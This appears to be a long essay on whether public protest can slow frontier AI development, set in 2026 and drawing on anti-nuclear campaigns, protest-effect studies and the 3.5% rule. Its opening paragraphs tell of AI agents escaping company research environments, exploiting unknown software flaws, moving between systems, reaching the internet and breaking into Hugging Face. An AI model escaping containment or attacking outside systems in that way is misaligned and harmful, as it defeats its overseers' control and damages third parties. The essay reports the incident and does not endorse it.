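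OpenAI's response closely matched the incident, in which a model had escaped. During the September pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and that OpenAI then fixed the flaws. A company mainly trying to satisfy protesters would have had little reason to restart as soon as the repairs were done. OpenAI would probably not have paused on those dates if no model had escaped, however many people had marched.

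Anthropic's delay had no such obvious trigger, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. In September he had given two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up its own development, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He added that similar but less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. So an accident at one company can influence another months later, even if it does not determine when that company pauses.

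Amodei attributed his change of mind to changes in AI and did not mention protest as a reason. He wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 had "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. Campaigners might reply that an earlier agreement would have been ready when the danger arrived.

### The employees' letter and the regulators

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that chief executives and chief scientists were among the first signatories. The number of signatories later passed 1,200. The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international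 coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

The letter gave executives a phrase and showed them that many of their staff shared the concern. Amodei used the phrase in the title of his essay and linked to the letter. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay's publication on 12 September. That speed suggests the argument inside the companies was already well advanced. OpenAI's Sam Altman said pacing had been "a primary topic" there in recent weeks, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

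But some of the bosses signed the letter too, so it was not a case of workers forcing them to act. It also came after the July incident, which may have caused both the letter and the pauses. The letter's most likely effect was to make a slowdown easier to discuss in public, much as the common-knowledge argument predicts. Geoffrey Miller would expect companies to listen to their engineers, but these engineers spoke up without needing to be told that their work was evil.

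Regulators had already shown they could hold back a model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar abilities. These interventions affected access to finished models, not training, but they may still have persuaded executives that a planned slowdown was better than a sudden order. In September, however, Trump rejected the call for a slower pace.

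### How much public pressure mattered

Public pressure could have affected the companies without appearing in their explanations, because executives rarely say that they changed course to improve their reputation or prevent a law. Alberto notes in the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that by the time Amodei published his proposal, worry about AI had gone mainstream, partly because of Jacob Coxon's resignation. A slowdown that might once have made a company look weak could now win it praise.

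That explanation fits Anthropic's delay better than OpenAI's. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November, four weeks after voters elected a Democratic Congress and while calls for new restrictions were growing. A company expecting tougher laws has good reason to show restraint and influence what those laws require. In the same essay, Amodei set out principles for federal legislation, including a limit on how quickly companies could use new models to improve their successors. Anthropic adopted a trial version of that limit, a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for such research.

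The timing also fits a financial explanation. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, argues that slower development could help AI companies, because each new model costs more than the last and investors can see a clearer route to profit if the race slows. Anthropic's share price rose by 16% on the day of the announcement, although investors may have been reacting to other news.

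The marches probably had little direct effect. Only a few hundred people attended the largest, and OpenAI's pauses followed security failures rather than demonstrations. Wider public concern may have mattered more, by making voters receptive to regulation and making it less embarrassing for companies to slow down. Without that concern, OpenAI would probably still have stopped to repair its systems. Anthropic might also have delayed its model, but it would have had less reason to announce the delay alongside a plan for new laws.

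Competition law is one obstacle to the promise the marchers wanted. If rival companies agreed among themselves to slow down, a court could treat the agreement as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Until Congress or the courts settle the question, each company's lawyers have a reason to advise against signing even a conditional pause.

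## What anti-nuclear campaigns and studies of protest show

Campaigners who want governments to restrain AI often say that ordinary people have forced governments to restrain a deadly technology before. Noah Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, argues that pressure from anti-nuclear movements led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. "Governments moved because people demanded action," he writes. The comparison is obvious because nuclear weapons could also kill a large part of humanity, and each side in that race also said it could not stop alone. But historians disagree about how much the movements achieved.

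### Mothers, milk and baby teeth

The campaign against nuclear testing appealed to family welfare in a way almost anyone could understand. Atmospheric tests scattered strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats much like calcium. It settled on pastures, cows ate it with the grass, and children who drank the milk absorbed it into their bones and teeth.

In December 1958 a group of doctors and scientists in St. Louis, Missouri, began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. The Baby Tooth Survey measured the strontium-90 in the teeth and compared children born in different years. The first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed levels rising among children born during the 1950s. The survey eventually found that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their baby teeth as children born in 1950.

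Popular accounts say that these findings helped persuade President Kennedy to sign the test ban, but he could only have known about the earlier and smaller rise. The fifty-fold figure relied on teeth from children born in 1963, who did not start losing them until about 1969. The survey measured exposure, not illness, so it did not show that fallout had harmed any particular child. But it gave parents a number for something they couldn't see and let them contribute to the research by posting a tooth.

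The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961 after a three-year pause, and the United States soon did the same. Dagmar Wilson, a children's book illustrator and mother of three, phoned her friends and asked them to phone theirs. On 1 November about 50,000 women, by the usual estimate, demonstrated in 60 American cities under the name Women Strike for Peace. The following January, Kennedy told reporters that he had seen the women picketing the White House in the rain and considered their message received.

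In December 1962 the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated suspected communists, summoned Dagmar Wilson and other members of Women Strike for Peace. Amy Swerdlow, a historian who had belonged to the group, describes the hearing in *Ladies' Day at the Capitol* (1982). Women filled the room, some with babies, and applauded the witnesses and gave them flowers. One witness, Blanche Posner, told the congressmen that when mothers put breakfast on the table, they saw strontium-90 and iodine-131 as well as cereal and milk. The committee's investigations had ruined careers in other movements, but it looked foolish questioning the loyalty of women worried about fallout in milk, and newspapers made fun of it.

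### Who won the test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave Women Strike for Peace and other campaigners much of the credit for moving the president towards the treaty. The historian Lawrence Wittner makes a similar case in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997). An article published by the University of Notre Dame goes further, claiming that progress on nuclear arms control has usually resulted from protest and organised advocacy. Public support also mattered after the signing, because the treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Kennedy encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for it, polls moved strongly in its favour, and the Senate approved it by 80 to 19.

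Other historians emphasise diplomacy. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and they began looking for ways to reduce the danger. In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), Marc Trachtenberg treats the treaty as part of a wider settlement over Germany, in which the Soviet Union wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Diplomats had also been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, before Dagmar Wilson began her campaign. They could not agree on how to inspect for underground tests, which could look like earthquakes on instruments, so the treaty did not ban them.

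The crisis probably explains the timing better than the protests do, since the women's largest demonstration came almost two years before the treaty and produced no agreement by itself. But a frightened Kennedy could have chosen other ways to improve relations. Years of campaigning over fallout had made a test ban a popular first step and given him some confidence that voters would defend it.

The treaty reduced fallout in milk, which was the mothers' most immediate demand. It did much less to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, though the later tests were all underground, and much of the public lost interest once testing stopped contaminating food. Parents who campaigned over chatbots similarly won protection for children but no limits on the underlying technology.

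### The nuclear freeze

The next large American campaign tried to stop the arms race itself. In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check on the other. Like the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race demanded in 2026, her proposal did not require either side to stop alone.

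Supporters of the nuclear freeze started with local votes. In March 1982, 88% of 180 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze, and by November 1983 more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had done so, according to *Nuclear Freeze campaign*. On 12 June 1982, about three-quarters of a million people, including trade unionists, war veterans and Catholic bishops, marched through New York to Central Park, according to Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in all but Arizona.

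Congress moved more slowly. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed a weaker one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The resolution was not binding, and amendments had made the freeze conditional on later cuts in weapons. Three weeks later, the House voted to release money for the new MX nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that October. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against a Democrat who supported it.

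Supporters of Bloomington's ban on superintelligence hope that hundreds of local votes will force national governments to act. The nuclear freeze campaign had a similar strategy, and it won the local votes but did not get a freeze. Supporting the freeze resolution also committed members of Congress to little, since they could vote for it in early May and for the MX missile later that month.

### What the freeze may have changed anyway

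In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and a treaty cutting long-range weapons followed in 1991. Both agreements went further than a freeze because they reduced the number of weapons.

Supporters of the movement argue that it pushed Reagan to negotiate. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf concludes that public pressure helped bring his administration into negotiations. Truthout's *Reviving the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* adds that protests in allied countries led their governments to press Reagan to accept disarmament. There is good evidence for European influence. In November 1981, weeks after huge marches in several West European capitals, Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped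 its equivalents. Some of his officials expected Moscow to refuse, and it did, but six years later Mikhail Gorbachev accepted very similar terms.

Sceptics give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, after the freeze campaign had peaked. Reagan had also long disliked nuclear weapons, and could have sought an agreement without any protests. Even Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the arms race* (2026), by a scholar whose first book was about the freeze, says that Gorbachev made the agreements possible. It describes the outcome as both less and more than most activists had imagined. *Efficacy of AI activism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an estimate, based on little more than intuition, that protest accounted for 20–40% of Reagan's change of direction but only 5–15% of the later treaties. Those numbers are far more modest than Noah Wilson's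 claim.

Former participants also disagree about what the campaigns achieved. The peace scholar David Cortright, who has spent decades in such campaigns, draws on both experience and research when he writes about their influence on policy. A contributor to CounterPunch remembers bake sales, petition drives and a protest at a nuclear submarine yard that, he says, achieved nothing except team spirit. Neither is in a good position to know what Reagan would have done without the campaigns.

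In the most plausible account, the movement played a limited but useful part. Protest made it politically damaging for Western leaders to appear uninterested in arms control, so they made offers. Those offers produced nothing until the other side had a leader who wanted a deal. A campaign for an AI treaty could similarly have an American proposal ready and still wait years for a willing government in Beijing.

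### What *The Day After* did to its viewers

*The Day After* was the closest thing the freeze campaign had to a mass warning of extinction. About 100 million people saw the film on ABC on 20 November 1983. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how freeze groups got advance copies, trained local speakers and organised viewing parties for neighbours and churches, hoping to turn frightened viewers into members.

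The other side also expected the film *The Day After* to have a large effect. In a 1983 memo of the same name to Reagan's counsellor Edwin Meese, Hopkins predicted that the film could significantly change public opinion. According to GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), the Defense Department would help with the production only if the script made clear that the Soviets had caused the war, and the film-makers refused.

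Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone just before and just after the film's broadcast. They found that it did not transform views on defence or nuclear war, and that no new anti-nuclear crusade followed. The one surprise was that support for Reagan rose, as people rallied behind him. Overpeck also cites a George Washington University poll in which support for the freeze stayed the same, though this is probably the same research.

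One reason is that as many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze by 1982, so support could not rise much further. As many also doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one, and a film about the horror of nuclear war did not address that doubt. Reagan could also accept the film's message without changing his policy, and told the public that his weapons existed to prevent such a war.

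Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) found larger effects in *Fallout From The Day After* because they asked different questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people were thinking more about nuclear war and were more likely to say they intended to do something about it, especially if they had watched the film. But they also felt less able to make a difference. Many of the effects also appeared among people who had not seen the film, which the researchers attribute to the publicity around it. Other news may have contributed, since the Soviet Union walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

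Trippenbach and colleagues accept the film's reputation as a success, but these results complicate it. The film got people's attention and made them want to act, but it seems to have left them feeling as powerless as Ron Theusch, the truck driver who saw nothing he could do about AI. The mass panic that had been feared also did not happen. Overpeck reports that telephone lines set up to calm distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet.

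Reagan may have been the film's most important viewer. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and he became more conciliatory towards Moscow from autumn 1983. However, the Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* suggests that people exaggerate the film's influence on him because he had been an actor, and that it mostly reflected the mood of the time. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

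### Using rain to measure a protest

Historical cases like these have no control group. Large protests happen where many people are already angry, and angry voters might change the law whether or not anyone marched. To separate the effect of protest from the effect of that anger, researchers look for something that changes the size of a protest but is unrelated to local politics.

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rainfall to estimate how protests affect later politics. On 15 April 2009, the tax filing deadline, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies in 542 American counties. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended. The organisers had chosen the date in advance, and it rained in some places but not others. The researchers compared rainy and dry counties that had similar chances of rain on an April day, similar populations and similar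 voting records. Rain cut attendance roughly in half. If rain affected later politics only by keeping people at home, any later political difference between the counties can be attributed to the protests.

| Outcome | Difference where it stayed dry in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Attendance at the next year's rallies | About twice as high |
| Strong support for the Tea Party, October 2010 | 5.7 percentage points higher, against an average of 12% |
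| Republican votes for the House, November 2010 | 1.04 more per 100 residents |
| Republican share of the House vote, by county | 1.55 percentage points higher |
| Retirement of Democratic representatives | 9.4 percentage points more likely |
| Representatives' voting records in 2010 | About one more conservative vote out of 24 |

Dry counties had about 0.082 more protesters and 1.04 more votes per 100 residents than rainy ones. That is nearly 13 extra votes for each extra protester, close to the researchers' own estimate of about 12. Most of those votes must have come from people who did not protest.

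The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that rain affected votes only by reducing attendance at the rallies. A wet rally is less cheerful and makes worse television, which could reduce support for a movement even if the same number of people turned up. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (2024), the political scientist Jonathan Mellon lists nearly 200 other things that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which could bias a study like this. Madestam and colleagues tested their method by pretending that the rallies had taken place on other dates between 1980 and 2008. Rain did not have as large a combined effect on any of those dates. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, although the estimate of 12 votes per protester may still be too high.

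The common-knowledge argument would attribute such effects to a big crowd showing people how many others agree with them. Madestam and colleagues doubt that this fully explains them. If a crowd only revealed what people already thought, its influence should fade as polls and elections provided better information, but the effect on representatives did not fade. They think the rallies worked mainly by bringing together people who then set up local groups, raised money and persuaded their neighbours.

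This means that for AI campaigners, what marchers do afterwards may matter more than how many people see them. Tea Party rallies averaged about 800 people per county, twice the largest crowd at the AI protests in San Francisco, and hundreds took place on one day. The Tea Party also had friendly candidates and a major party to vote for. Twelve extra votes per marcher would help an AI campaign little if its supporters could not tell which candidate wanted to limit frontier training.

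### Peaceful and violent protest

Whether protests are peaceful or violent also affects how people vote. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that counties near peaceful protests gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6–2.5% more of the vote. Using rainfall, as Madestam and colleagues did, he estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5–7.9%. He thinks this was enough to decide that year's presidential election for Richard Nixon.

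In Wasow's account, the protests influenced votes through news coverage. Reporters wrote about rights when protesters were peaceful and about crime and disorder when they used violence. Peaceful marchers got sympathetic coverage, particularly when police or mobs attacked them. Civil-rights leaders planned for this, often marching in the morning so that film could reach New York for the evening news. They chose Selma, Alabama, partly because it was near television stations in Montgomery.

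The effect on salience was large but brief. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by the middle of 1963, then fell almost as quickly. An issue can therefore rise from near the bottom of the list within months, which is encouraging for anyone worried that only 1% named AI and computers in Gallup's polling. Campaigners would have to be ready to use the attention before it faded, as civil-rights groups were, with a bill already before Congress.

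But Wasow's results may not apply to AI campaigns. Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes the political scientist Ryan Enos, who warns that racial politics have changed since the 1960s and that the riots then were far more destructive than recent unrest. Enos and two colleagues also found that the 1992 Los Angeles riots increased local support for some liberal education measures, so violence does not always produce a conservative reaction. The Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home was one person's crime, not a riot, and nobody has measured its effect on opinion. Peaceful AI marchers also lack the publicity that civil-rights marchers got when opponents attacked them, because television news has little to show when police let 400 people walk past an office in San Francisco.

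### The 3.5% rule

Activists often say that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population takes part. The figure comes from Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard political scientist who worked with Maria Stephan to study campaigns against governments. Stated carefully, the rule is that no government has withstood a challenge by 3.5% of its people at a single peak event. Robson (2019), in *The '3.5% rule'*, popularized the bolder claim that peaceful protests of this size have "never failed to bring about change". His examples include the Philippines in 1986, where millions of protesters helped bring down Ferdinand Marcos.

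Chenoweth warns that the 3.5% figure describes past movements and is not a target for new ones. A passage quoted by Commons Library describes the crowd as usually "the tip of the iceberg", because many more people support the movement than march. A campaign that got 3.5% of the population onto the streets without that wider support might fail. Harvard Kennedy School's *3.5% rule* adds that successful movements won over people who had been loyal to the regime.

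The 3.5% rule has exceptions even among the kind of campaigns it describes. Chenoweth later identified two, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, as the activist Tanner (2021) recounts in *The rule of 3.5% has been broken*. Alexei Anisin argues that the original data left out some failed peaceful uprisings, which would make peaceful protest look more successful than it is (*3.5% rule*). Chenoweth has since updated the data. Mass movements for democracy have also become much less successful, failing in about 90% of cases since 2010, according to Harvard's Ash Center.

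A better reason not to apply the rule to AI is that Chenoweth and Stephan studied attempts to remove a ruler or end an occupation, which differ from attempts to change a policy in a democracy. A ruler falls when soldiers, officials and workers stop obeying, and a huge crowd can persuade them to stop. But a democratic government can ignore a march and wait for the next election. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* sympathetically criticizes Extinction Rebellion for basing its strategy on the rule.

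Anti-nuclear and Tea Party protests show how loosely size and success go together in a democracy. The shares in this table are approximate.

| Protest | People | Share of the country | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 1982 | 750,000 | 0.3% | No freeze |
| The Hague, October 1983 | 550,000 | 3.8% | The Dutch government delayed a decision on cruise missiles, then accepted them |
| Tea Party, April 2009 | 440,000–810,000 | 0.1–0.3% | More Republican votes and a more conservative Congress |

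Klandermans and Oegema studied the march in The Hague, which drew more than 3.5% of the Dutch population. The government still agreed in 1985 to take the missiles. The protesters had won a delay, and the missiles never arrived only because Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to the INF Treaty during it. The Tea Party protests drew a much smaller share of the population but apparently changed how members of Congress voted.

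In the United States today, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people. Even that many Americans could not stop AI training in China, and a company's directors don't depend on public obedience as a dictator does. They do depend on their engineers, which is one reason Geoffrey Miller hoped that stigma would work. Refusals by a few hundred key employees could matter more to a company than millions of marchers, but the 3.5% rule doesn't cover such refusals.

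### Where AI differs from the bomb

By the time Dagmar Wilson made her telephone calls, the public already knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city. People had seen the photographs of Hiroshima, and in 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. AI has had no comparable event, since the Hugging Face break-in killed nobody and produced no pictures. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey that Noah Wilson cites, 42% of Americans chose nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction and 4% chose AI, though concern about AI has probably grown since. Campaigners who warn of extinction from AI have to persuade people that the danger exists, which the freeze campaign rarely had to do.

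Governments also owned the bombs. Kennedy could order American tests to stop, and three governments could settle the test ban treaty among themselves. Private companies decide when to train a frontier model, so campaigners have to persuade a legislature to take control of that decision before a president can offer limits on training in negotiations. Companies can also spend money against candidates who support such a law. But their customers, investors and staff can leave, and they can be sued. Campaigners had no comparable leverage over a missile base.

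Genetically modified (GM) crops may be a closer comparison, because companies developed those too. *Go Mobilize*, by a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, draws on the campaigns against GM crops to assess whether protest could bring about an American pause on AI. The campaigns had considerable success in Europe, where supermarkets removed GM ingredients in the late 1990s and the European Union approved no new GM crops for about six years. But European shoppers gave up almost nothing by refusing GM food, since ordinary tomato paste, for example, tasted the same as the GM version.

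Many AI users would feel that limits on AI development made them give something up. A nuclear weapons freeze required no personal sacrifice from most voters, because they did not use the weapons in their daily lives. A limit on frontier training would not take away the chatbots people already use, but companies could still tell users that it would deny them better chatbots and possible medical advances.

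The gap in elite support between the nuclear freeze campaign and the campaign for an AI pause has narrowed. *Efficacy of AI activism* calls the shortage of political allies for a pause a major reason for pessimism, but suggests that protests could still raise awareness. Since then, Sanders and Casar have proposed banning superintelligence, and the heads of leading AI companies have endorsed a slower pace, though not a halt. A few prominent allies are not enough, since the freeze had much broader support in Congress and still failed.

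An AI treaty would also be harder to verify than the 1963 nuclear test ban. Instruments could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away, which made that treaty fairly easy to enforce. Satellites can find a large data centre, but their images can't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Finding out would require inspections or monitoring equipment on the chips, and disagreement over inspections kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty.

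Campaigners have nothing like strontium-90 to measure, either. The St. Louis scientists could tell parents that a known substance was in their children's teeth and that there was more of it each year. Tests can show that a new AI model is better at hacking than the last one, but they measure what it can do, not harm it has already done to anyone's family. METR's count of the agents that attacked Hugging Face comes closer, but it describes a single incident, and a parent would have to take METR's word for what it meant for her children.
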